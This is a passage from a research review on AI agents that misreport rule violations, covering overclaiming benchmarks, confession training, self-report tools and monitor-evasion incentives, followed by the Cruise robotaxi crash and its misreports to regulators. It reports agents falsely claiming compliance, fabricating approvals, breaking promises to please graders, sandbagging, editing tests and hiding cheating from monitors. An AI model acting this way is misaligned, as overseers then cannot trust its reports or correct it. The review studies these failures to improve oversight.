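| Type of final report | Runs |
|---|---|
| False claim of compliance | 60 |
| Description of the action without calling it a violation | 49 |
| Disclosure of the violation, with a justification | 43 |
| Disclosure of the violation | 24 |
| No mention of the violation | 2 |

Only 67 of the 178 reports (38%) disclosed the violation. Few of the others simply omitted it. For example, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required sign-off, which sent notices to 6,412 email subscribers, and then reported that the update was still a draft awaiting approval.

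Models differed widely in how often they falsely claimed compliance after a violation. The judge found such claims after 12 of the 20 violations it reviewed for Gemma 4 26B, and after 12 of the 19 for Muse Glimmer 30B. It found none in ten cases from Qwen 3.8 27B, five from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a single case from GLM 5.3. These last three results are weak evidence that the models rarely make false claims, because a model that did so after a quarter of its violations would still have a 6% chance of making none in 10 cases and a 24% chance of making none in 5.

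The researchers also drew the sample only from tasks where a model broke the rule with persistence but followed it without persistence. Of the 1,016 document-rule violations with persistence, 700 came from tasks where the same model had also broken the rule without persistence, so the judge never considered the reports on those violations. The researchers took at most ten cases per model for each position of the rule, which gives models with few violations more weight than in a random sample. The 60 false claims therefore don't show that agents lie about a third of their violations.

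Counting violations from agents' own reports can mislead, because the six models with the most violations disclosed 24 of their 119 judged violations (20%), while the other six disclosed 43 of 59 (73%). Under persistence, Gemma 4 26B broke document rules in 79.9% of runs and disclosed 1 of its 20 judged violations. DeepSeek V4 Pro broke them in 14.4% of runs and disclosed 8 of 13. If those disclosure rates held for all violations, an overseer who relied on confessions would learn of violations in about 4% of the Gemma runs and 9% of the DeepSeek runs, and would conclude that the DeepSeek model was more dangerous.

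Comparing a report with other documents does not always expose a false claim. Muse Glimmer 30B had to submit a regulatory return that still lacked the finance chief's signature. It added a note falsely stating that he had approved the return by email. It then submitted the return and presented the approval as fact in its final report. Because the report matches the note, a reviewer would need evidence that the agent could not have written, such as the finance chief's own account.

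Lee and colleagues checked the judge by having it label 21 runs twice, and it chose the same type of report both times in 18 of them. The test compares the judge only with itself, and three disagreements in 21 are enough to matter when a model's record has five or ten cases. The tasks are also artificial in one important respect. An employee who lacks a signature can usually ask someone, but the benchmark removes that option so that every agent faces the conflict. This makes violations easier to study, but the results are weak evidence of how often they occur in offices.

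### False beliefs and false statements

Some of the false claims of compliance may have been honest. In 37 of the 178 judged violations, the agent broke the rule by mistake or while running what it treated as a test. An agent that thinks its command was only a trial may sincerely report that it changed nothing.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, propose a definition that separates such mistakes from dishonesty. For any claim, let $t$ be the truth, $j$ the agent's judgment when it writes its report, and $y$ what the report states. Each is either yes or no. An "honesty bug" occurs when faithful reporting is required and

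$$y \neq j$$

whatever the value of $t$. If $y = j$ but both differ from $t$, the report is honest but rests on a false belief. An agent can also be dishonest by accident of fact: if it wrongly believes that a check failed and reports that it passed, its report is true but still conflicts with its judgment.

An execution record can show that an agent's report $y$ differs from what happened, $t$, but it does not contain what the agent believed, $j$. Suppose a log records one failed software test, and the agent reports that all tests passed. The report is false, but Xiao and colleagues would call the verdict on honesty inconclusive. If the agent had also written in its reasoning just before the report that a test had failed, they would treat the contradiction as evidence of an honesty bug.

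That conclusion assumes that written reasoning reflects the agent's judgment, which may not always be true. The paper cites a case in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload data to an outside server, although its reasoning described answering without any tools. Researchers could also ask the agent afterwards, but its judgment may have changed by then. The paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiments of its own, so the reliability of either method remains to be tested.

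The robot hand made no statement, so it was neither honest nor dishonest. The tampering datasets also contain no reports by agents. They test whether a detector can extract information about the true outcome from a model's internal representations. Such information might one day provide evidence about $j$.

The overclaiming study compares $y$ with the execution record. This detects false statements but doesn't show whether the agent knew they were false. The record was in the agent's context, which makes ignorance less likely but doesn't rule it out. An agent that delegates may repeat a subagent's false claim without checking it. Smyth and colleagues also describe agents that approved a defective proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form. They suggest that these agents may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one they were given. An agent that did this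 could sincerely believe the proof was sound.

Unfinished-Bench provides more evidence about what agents believed, because its judge read their reasoning. But most of that evidence concerns whether an agent knew the rule, and an agent can know a rule without realising that its action broke it. The judge did not record what each agent believed about its own conduct when the agent wrote its final report.

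The definition of an honesty bug also excludes omissions and implied claims. The 213 omissions in the overclaiming study would not count, although they also left readers without information they needed. The definition is too narrow by itself for deciding whether to trust a safety report. It is mainly useful for choosing a remedy, because training an agent to be candid cannot correct a false belief.

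### When the agent follows its grader

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for overclaiming but tested neither. One is that graders reward convincing final reports even though they cannot verify the work behind them. The other is that the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks.

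*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* provides evidence that an agent's beliefs about the grader can cause dishonest behaviour. In one task, an agent must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming assignment. The researchers invented training documents in which either the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often copies of an early and a late version of o3 broke the promise, over about 300 runs each.

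| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late version kept its promise depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted, even when the company's leaders wanted something else. Without any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded completion. The absolute rates call for some caution, because documents that discuss honesty may temporarily make any model more honest. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version, which led the researchers to suspect this effect.

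A broken promise is not quite a misreport, because a promise concerns future conduct. In a second task, which comes closer to misreporting, the agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in regulatory reports. Beliefs about the grader again affected the early version a little and the late version a lot.

The researchers also checked whether later versions had become more responsive to authority in general. They repeated the experiment with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and had the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law conflict with one another. Across 14 programming tests, the grader's influence grew during training, though the growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The relative influence of the other three changed little.

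Training that rewards cheating can strengthen a model's tendency to adapt its behavior to what it believes about the grader. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks where it learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. Beliefs about the grader shifted one of this model's coding habits by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points for the model trained this way and 2 for the original. The documents about the grader never mentioned the cheating methods the models had learned, which suggests that the models had acquired a broader habit of pleasing the grader.

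In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version of o3 recalled that the leadership condemned broken commitments, predicted that the grade would depend on the tests, and planned to make the promise and then break it. This is the kind of direct evidence that Xiao and colleagues ask for, but written reasoning will not always provide it. In tests for reward-seeking, the early and late versions aimed their final actions at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, but wrote about the grader in only 30% to 32%.

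Most of these tasks were short programming exercises, and the implanted beliefs did not always affect the agent's behavior in more complex ones. The results still raise a problem for honesty tests. A late version that believed honesty would earn the reward broke its promise in only 9% of runs, so an evaluator whose test suggested that honesty would be rewarded would have seen mostly honest behavior.

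## Experiments in training agents to admit violations

The late version of o3 usually kept its promise when it believed that honesty would earn the reward. Developers might therefore get honest reports by rewarding them directly, but they usually can't tell which reports are honest. If they could detect every violation, they could penalise the violations and would not need the agent's account. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method for cases where developers can't tell whether a report is honest.

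### How confession training works

A confession is a second output that a model produces on request, after its main answer. The training has four steps:

1. The model answers a user's request. The reward for this answer combines correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message asks the model for a report on its answer.
3. The model lists every explicit or implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
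4. A separate judge model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. Training applies this score only to the report.

An admission cannot lower the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on a test and then admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* adds that OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-5 on confessions 25% of the time and used separate examples for confessions and ordinary tasks.

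The judge is given only the request, the answer and the confession, with no ground-truth label showing whether the model really broke an instruction. Developers can therefore add confession training to any reinforcement learning task, not just to specially built tests of honesty. But the judge can verify only what those materials show. It can read the code if the answer is a computer program, but it cannot confirm a delivery robot's report that it touched nobody if the robot's account is its only evidence.

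### Why an honest confession might pay

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins its argument for the method with a hard programming task. A genuine attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and cheating has a 50% chance, so training on the main answer favours cheating.

The confession offers a different choice. Let $f$ be the probability that the judge accepts a false denial, and $h$ the probability that it accepts an honest admission. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns nothing, honesty pays when

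$$h>f$$

If a false denial fools the judge half the time, an honest admission earns more reward on average as long as the judge verifies it more than half the time. If the judge verifies 90% of honest admissions ($h=0.9$), admitting the cheat earns 0.9 on average and denying it earns 0.5. Admitting can earn more even if the judge is as easy to fool as the tests were, because honesty is now easier. Solving the problem was hard, but a model that cheated can simply point to the line of code where it did so. The judge can also check one named fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults.

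Both probabilities depend on the violation. Barak and colleagues expect blatant, deliberate misbehaviour to be the easiest to prove, so their argument is weakest for subtle violations. Suppose, using invented figures, that a judge would notice a hidden violation 1% of the time but misunderstand an honest explanation of it 5% of the time. Denial then earns an average reward of 0.99, and admission earns 0.95. This is a version of the SmartVault problem, where a reporter that predicts what people will believe can score better than one that reports the truth.

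The incentive also disappears if developers punish what the model admits. In the earlier example, honesty had an advantage of 0.4. If every accepted admission reduced the model's task reward by 1, honesty would earn 0.9 less, and denial would earn more than honesty. ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to train misbehaviour away would select for dishonest models as well as well-behaved ones.

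Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar payoff rule on small language models. In one task, a model judges whether a program is correct. The verdict "correct" always earns $b$, because tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. The verdict "buggy" earns $r$, but only if the model also supplies an input that makes the program fail, which it manages with probability $p$. On a buggy program, the simple comparison favours honesty when

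$$pr>b$$

With $r=1$ and $b=0.5$, the condition $pr > b$ gives the same 50% threshold as in the argument for confessions. The researchers tested seven setups with logic problems, programs and school mathematics. When $pr$ exceeded $b$, no run ended in collapse, which they defined as honest verdicts in at most 20% of relevant cases. Some runs slightly below the threshold also stayed honest, because the models got better at proving faults before they stopped trying.

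The simple rule did not account for two effects. Just above the threshold, honesty on the programming task fell almost to zero before it recovered, because half the programs were correct and training on those pushed the model towards the verdict "correct" for every program. A developer who stopped training early would have concluded that the reward had failed. And when $pr$ was three times $b$, the two code models wrongly called 55% and 48% of correct programs buggy. These models were reporting on programs and not on their own conduct, but the result suggests that rewarding admissions too heavily could produce false ones.

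### A judge that could not count

OpenAI's researchers tested their argument by using a weak judge for both the main answer and the confession. The model had to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words, such as a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by adding word-count labels to its sentences. In one published example, the opening sentence has 11 words but is labeled "(12)".

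As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the word limits. But the confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. By the end, the model admitted nearly every failure. In the letter example, it confessed that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words and that the answer did not comply.

This experiment is the best evidence that a confession can improve while the main answer becomes more misleading. But the task suits the argument for confessions unusually well, because anyone can check a word count once a report points to the sentence. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on the same task without confessions, so it doesn't show how often such a model would have admitted the trick when asked.

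### Results by type of violation

The main tests put a version of GPT-5 Thinking in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over these tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it had misbehaved in half of its responses, and 44% if it had misbehaved in a tenth of them.

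*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research published by DeepLearning.AI, breaks the results down further. There were 12 evaluations, covering instruction-following, resistance to manipulation, factual accuracy and an impossible task, which was to write a script that takes essentially no time to run. When the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of the 12. Five evaluations tested for hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact:

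| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to only 95.3%, so rates calculated from them are approximate. The model hid about 7% of its hallucinations (2.9 out of 42.1). It also confessed to a hallucination in about 21% of the answers that had none (11 out of 53.2), and about 22% of its confessions were false. An overseer who acted on every confession would catch most hallucinations but also reject many sound answers.

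The rate of false confessions varies between models. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. For four such traits, Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. There were only 40 questions per trait, and the models come from different companies, so the difference may have little to do with the models' age.

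Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. Another model sorted each confession by how clearly it described the violation. The confessions changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state that this had made it fail a specific objective, and less likely to write that it was unsure whether it had misbehaved.

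The confessions appeared to get worse on one evaluation, which tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. In most of the apparent failures, the trained model admitted to submitting incorrect answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe these as borderline cases, but the missing motive matters because an evaluator who learns only that some answers were wrong may still underestimate what the model can do.

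### Confusion and knowing misbehaviour

OpenAI found that when a model failed to confess a violation, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. It also found that models confessed more reliably when they had misbehaved knowingly.

This fits the argument for confessions, since a model can easily point to a cheat it planned but cannot give evidence of a mistake it has not noticed. The method therefore works best on misreports and worst on perception errors, because a judge that reads the same faulty sensor log as the robot will accept its honest but false confession.

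These tests may also have found few deliberate lies because they were designed to tempt the model to misbehave in its main answer, not to lie in its confession. Even before confession training, the model did not deliberately leave violations out. Training clearly made the confessions more definite, and perhaps more thorough. But apart from the word-count experiment, these tests are weak evidence that training could get a dishonest model to confess honestly.

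### Confessions and written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that text for signs of misbehaviour. Barak and colleagues compared monitors that read this reasoning with monitors that read confessions, using datasets designed to test reasoning monitors. The monitors that read confessions often did worse, although confessions sometimes improved detection. Several of the datasets test whether a hint or bias influenced an answer, which is not necessarily a violation, so they may understate the value of confessions. A comparison based on cheating would be more relevant.

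Written reasoning can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, while a confession follows a fixed form and may miss them. But confessions also worked when the model had produced no written reasoning, so they may remain useful if future models reason in ways people cannot read. A confessing model can also draw on internal information from its original answer that never appeared in the text, though Barak and colleagues had not yet measured how much this helps.

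Newer models have made a second source of evidence more valuable. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. Most of the evidence came from tests where researchers told the model to evade the monitors. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The tests did not measure whether a model that hides its reasoning would also give a false confession.

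*Split Personality Training* (2026) makes the honest reporter a small add-on that is switched off while the model does its main task, so training the reporter cannot change how the model does that task. Confession training could affect the main answer because it changes the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that produce it.

### Training agents to call a reporting tool

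A confession comes after the work is done, when an agent may already have caused harm. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to report misbehaviour while they were acting. The agents had a tool called `report_scheming()`, and the training made them habitually call it when they misbehaved covertly. The method does not try to make an agent honest or change its goals.

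The researchers built 45 artificial environments in which an agent did a user's task while following instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After filtering, each model had about 400 pairs of contrasting runs. A labeller who knew the side task identified every action that contributed to it, and the researchers inserted a call to the reporting tool beside each. They then trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the edited runs.

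They tested the models in 15 other environments, which involved writing code, administering computer systems and doing simulated office work. The test runs were about twice as long as the training runs, and agents had up to 70 tools. The main measure was the share of runs in which the agent completed the hidden task without detection:

| Model | Before training | After training | Undetected share of successful hidden tasks, if success rates stayed the same |
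|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% | 22% |

The last column is an estimate, calculated by dividing the second figure by the first. For GPT-4.1, the estimate is supported by the researchers' finding that training left the rate of successful hidden tasks largely unchanged. After training, GPT-4.1 probably still concealed about one in nine of its successful hidden tasks, and GPT-4.1 mini probably still concealed more than two in five.

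Self-reports raised almost no false alarms when agents had no hidden task. The researchers compared them with a separate GPT-4.1 monitor that read the agents' outputs and was allowed to raise false alarms in 5% of innocent runs. Even with that allowance, the monitor missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that self-reports caught. Self-reports did better when each action looked normal by itself, as when an agent kept choosing expensive flights from a favoured vendor. The monitor did as well or better when a single action, such as downloading malware, revealed the attack.

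Training an agent to ignore hidden instructions also reduced undetected attacks, but GPT-4.1 then followed only 4% of harmless system instructions, down from 97%. Training the agent to report misbehaviour avoided this problem because it did not teach the agent to refuse anything. Each individual defence was less effective under adversarial testing, and combinations of defences did best.

In most of these tests, the agent's instructions spelled out the hidden task, so it could easily recognise what it was doing. The researchers therefore ran office scenarios in which nobody told the agent to misbehave. The agent managed a company's inbox, discovered that an executive wanted to replace it, and had a chance to blackmail him or leak confidential information. The reporting habit carried over to these scenarios and grew stronger with more training examples.

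*Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) objects that training an agent to use a reporting tool does not directly address its willingness to report, since an agent may know how to use the tool and still choose not to. Lee, Chen and Korbak would probably accept this distinction, because they rely on a habit they expect an agent to find hard to suppress. Their results support that expectation for the models they tested, all of which are well behind current systems.

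### When penalties favour concealment

Both methods leave the reward for misbehaviour in place and add a reason to report it. A more obvious approach is to penalise every violation that a monitor detects. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) used a mathematical model to determine when such a penalty stops cheating and when it only makes it harder to detect.

In the model, an agent faces some tasks that it can solve and others that are impossible. It can work honestly, cheat openly or cheat in a concealed way. A completed task earns 1, whether the agent solved it or cheated. Cheating costs $k$, and concealment costs a further $c$. The monitor detects open cheating with probability $d_O$ and concealed cheating with a lower probability, $d_K$. Under the penalty, detected cheating earns no reward, so the average payoffs are

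$$\text{open: } 1-d_O-k \qquad\qquad \text{concealed: } 1-d_K-c-k$$

Concealed cheating earns a higher net reward than open cheating whenever $d_O-d_K>c$. In Hochberg's example, the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating, $k$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.02. Honest work subtracts 0.05 from the net reward. The table also includes a possible remedy, a reward of 1 for reporting that a task is impossible. The developer checks a random 20% of these reports and gives no reward for those it finds false.

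| Action under the penalty | Payoff on a solvable task | Payoff on an impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.95 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Reporting the task as impossible, if rewarded | 0.80 | 1 |

Before the penalty was added, open cheating earned a reward of 0.99 on every task. The penalty restores honest work on solvable tasks, but on impossible tasks, without the reporting reward, it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating. The monitor would have to catch more than 97% of concealed cheating for it to earn less than giving up. A larger penalty would help only if the monitor flagged concealed cheating more often than honest work.

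The developer may not notice any of this. If 30% of tasks are impossible, the share of runs the monitor flags falls from 29% to 3%, and the penalty appears to have worked. A second monitor that isn't used in training and catches 60% of concealed cheating would still flag 18% of runs.

Removing the reward for cheating, for instance by repairing the tests, avoids the problem because the agent then gains nothing by concealing. The reporting reward can also work, as the last row of the table shows. But an agent is often unsure whether a task is impossible. With the values above, an agent that puts the chance between about 8% and 35% still does best by concealing. Checking only 14% of reports would eliminate this range, but the agent would report every task it thought had more than an 8% chance of being impossible, including many it could have solved.

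The timing of the reward for reporting also matters. Hochberg simulated a small neural network that learned all its tasks together. When the reward was introduced at the same time as the penalty, 50 of 100 runs still ended in concealed cheating, whereas 98 of 100 ended in honest reports when the reward came first. On solvable tasks, a report is false and earns less reward than honest work, so training on those tasks may suppress reporting on all tasks before it can spread. Bottman and Oblomkov also found that it helps to start with a high reward for honesty. A model that began with a high reward stayed at least 67% honest after they cut the reward, while the same model trained at the lower level from the start was at most 47% honest after 160 steps.

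Hochberg's payoff figures are illustrative and were not fitted to any real system. He also reanalysed 266 published training runs of two language models, in which a detector that reads a model's internal activations had penalised signs of deception. Of 119 runs with low detector scores, 75 produced models whose pass rate on a visible programming test was more than 10 percentage points higher than on the full set of tests. But serious failures, with gaps above 30 points, fell from 72% of runs with no penalty to 53%, 34% and 14% as the penalty increased. As Hochberg concludes, the data show that a low score can hide bad behaviour, but not that penalties caused the hiding.

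The other experiments he reviews had mixed results. In one, researchers penalised models for responses that a lie detector flagged. The models answered honestly when the detector was more accurate, but they learned to evade a less accurate one and deceived in over 85% of their responses. In another, penalising obvious cheating in programming tasks removed the cheating. These results are consistent with the model, in which the outcome depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor catches, but none of the studies measured the detection rates and costs needed to test it properly. According to Hochberg, OpenAI already leaves the training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a run, because changing them could select for concealment.

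### Newer models and later training

OpenAI's confession tests used GPT-5 Thinking, which newer models have overtaken. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tried a related idea on GPT-5.6 Sol without any training. The model read 100 logs in which an important database query had never returned. For each log, it had to answer a question that only the missing data could settle and fill in a form with a section for unresolved problems. In 70 cases the answer did not mention the missing data, and the form did not mention it in any of those cases either. Yet when Rocchia asked directly whether any data was missing, the model answered correctly every time.

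A model that has learned to admit failures may stop doing so reliably during later training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small Qwen model that already admitted failed attempts at number puzzles and trained it further, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated the training 20 times. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

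Tiny differences in training could greatly change how often a model admitted violations. Changing only how the computer divided up the calculations, which affects rounding, produced admission rates from 19% to 85%. Ten runs that continued from the same halfway point with different random choices ended between 11% and 88%. The spread was also large in a model with 7 billion parameters, but smaller tests on the Gemma and Phi model families did not show it. A developer who measured honest reporting in one training run could therefore get a very different result from the next, even if both models were equally good at the task.

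Rewarding admissions directly can increase or restore them, but only while the model still makes some, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. Feng and colleagues also tried penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. In the small model, this cut the variation in admission rates by about half, but the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. In the larger model, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and the model solved slightly more puzzles.

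*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a similar loss in groups of agents trained on shared rewards. In tests of oversight, the agents refused to approve a product that was a fire risk or to join a cyberattack, and they kept recognising such problems through almost all of training. But in two of three scenarios, they became less likely to report the problem to a human. The researchers suggest this happened because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside their group, though their experiments did not isolate the cause.

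## Investigations of vehicles and aircraft in service

Researchers who test agents in a simulator, or plant defects for them to find, know what happened. After an incident on a public road, investigators have to reconstruct it from recordings, witness accounts and the vehicle's own data. The company that operates the vehicle usually holds most of this evidence.

One of the best-documented cases is a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involving a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company knew and what it told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed what the vehicle did. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' findings into one timeline.

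### The Cruise collision

At about 9:29 p.m., a pedestrian was crossing a street against the signal. She walked through the Cruise vehicle's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise vehicle, which had nobody on board. The Nissan's driver fled.

| Seconds from the Cruise vehicle's impact | What happened |
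|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk while the vehicle is travelling at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the vehicle's lane, and the vehicle has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The vehicle's software stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She enters the vehicle's lane about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands the vehicle to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
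| 0 | The vehicle hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classes the impact as a side collision |
| 1.78 | The vehicle stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip causes the software to slow the vehicle |
| 8.8 | The vehicle comes to its final stop, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The software tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan accurately until they collided. About two seconds earlier, the paths it predicted for them were already consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. The vehicle accelerated the whole time she was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

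In a summary of the findings, Cruise wrote that its vehicle "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian. Exponent's analysis does not fully support this, because the vehicle would not have touched her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. A human driver could not have reacted that fast, but Koopman notes that at least some drivers would have slowed down earlier, when they saw a person stranded in the next lane.

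### Why the vehicle moved again

After a collision, the software either kept the vehicle stationary or pulled it over out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on what the vehicle had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classified this impact as a side collision, so it chose to pull over.

The software worked out the location of the impact from the positions of objects it had tracked just before. By then it was tracking the pedestrian only intermittently, and the vehicle's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. The software therefore had the wrong position for her during and after the impact. An error in its map also contributed, because the software did not recognise that the vehicle was already in the outermost lane.

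Other sensor data contained evidence that the pedestrian was trapped. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. One front wheel spun because her body was resisting the vehicle's movement. This wheel slip ended the manoeuvre, which could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. But the software treated the slip as a problem with the vehicle's motion and never identified a trapped person.

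This was a perception error, but the rule for what the vehicle did after a collision made the consequences worse. The vehicle started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but the dragging had already begun. If the vehicle had waited for them after every collision, it could have avoided dragging her despite misjudging the impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

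Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The system could not handle this situation, so a test for broken components alone would have missed the problem. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that, with the update, the vehicle would have remained stationary.

### What Cruise knew and what it reported

People corrected the vehicle's error within hours, largely using its own data. A remote operator had seen the pedestrian land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, according to notes a Cruise employee took later. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that this information reached Cruise's own employees that night.

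At first, managers relied on a 14-second video that the vehicle had sent within minutes. It showed the collision but ended before the vehicle moved again. Cruise made a slower, 21-second version to show reporters. A 45-second recording from nine cameras showed the dragging. It was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28, when it had finished processing the rest of the vehicle's data.

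By then, a director had worked out from the remote-assistance data that the vehicle had moved with the pedestrian underneath. He posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a channel with 77 employees, and staff discussed it at a 6:00 meeting of more than 100 people.

Cruise's statement to the press began as an honest error and became a misreport without any change in wording. At 12:16 a.m., the communications team, which did not yet know about the second movement, drafted a line for reporters stating that the vehicle "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Staff were still giving reporters that line in the afternoon, although senior members of the team had learned that it was false. Leaders had decided against correcting the public account, partly to avoid more news coverage.

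What Cruise disclosed on 3 October depended on the audience:

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them about the dragging |
|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that ended at about the moment of impact, and the false line about a complete stop |
| San Francisco mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems and no explanation |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | A video that did not play through to the dragging, then the full video by file transfer, then a written report that omitted the dragging |
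| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Disputed: most Cruise attendees recalled showing the full video, while the department recalled one that ended at the first stop |
| City police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |

A forensic examination of the presenter's computer could not establish which video he had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles, but Cruise's staff agreed that nobody had told the department about the dragging. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

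Cruise's staff had planned to show the video without describing it and then answer questions. In the meeting with NHTSA, connection problems interrupted the video, and two attendees recalled that the presenter paused it after the impact and never restarted it. Yet notes from a preparatory meeting record a company lawyer's view that the vehicle's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly".

A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the written report to NHTSA, and the same lawyer had to approve it before he filed it. The form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the report described only the initial collision. The required update, ten days after the accident, also omitted the dragging and stated that there was nothing new. Cruise first described the dragging in a written crash report on 3 November.

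The investigations reached different conclusions about intent. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors, did not find that Cruise's employees had deliberately misled regulators, but it did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced a $500,000 fine and an agreement to defer prosecution while the company met certain conditions, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The firm's finding and the charge do not directly contradict each other, because the finding was largely about the meetings and the charge was about the written report.

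NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, imposed a separate civil penalty of $1.5 million. Cruise had also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. Those crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries.

The two failures need different remedies. Better perception might have kept the vehicle stationary, and a complete report from the company would have informed the regulator sooner, but neither would have corrected the other failure. NHTSA did not have to rely on the written report, because Cruise had sent it the full video about an hour earlier. An NHTSA official later told Cruise that the agency had learned of the dragging from that video.

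### Tesla's check for impaired cameras

The Cruise vehicle had several kinds of sensor and misinterpreted their data. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, relies only on cameras to detect what is on the road ahead. Tesla began phasing out radar for this task in mid-2021. It also introduced degradation detection, software meant to detect when glare, dust or other conditions impair the cameras and to warn the driver.

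NHTSA opened an investigation of this software in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

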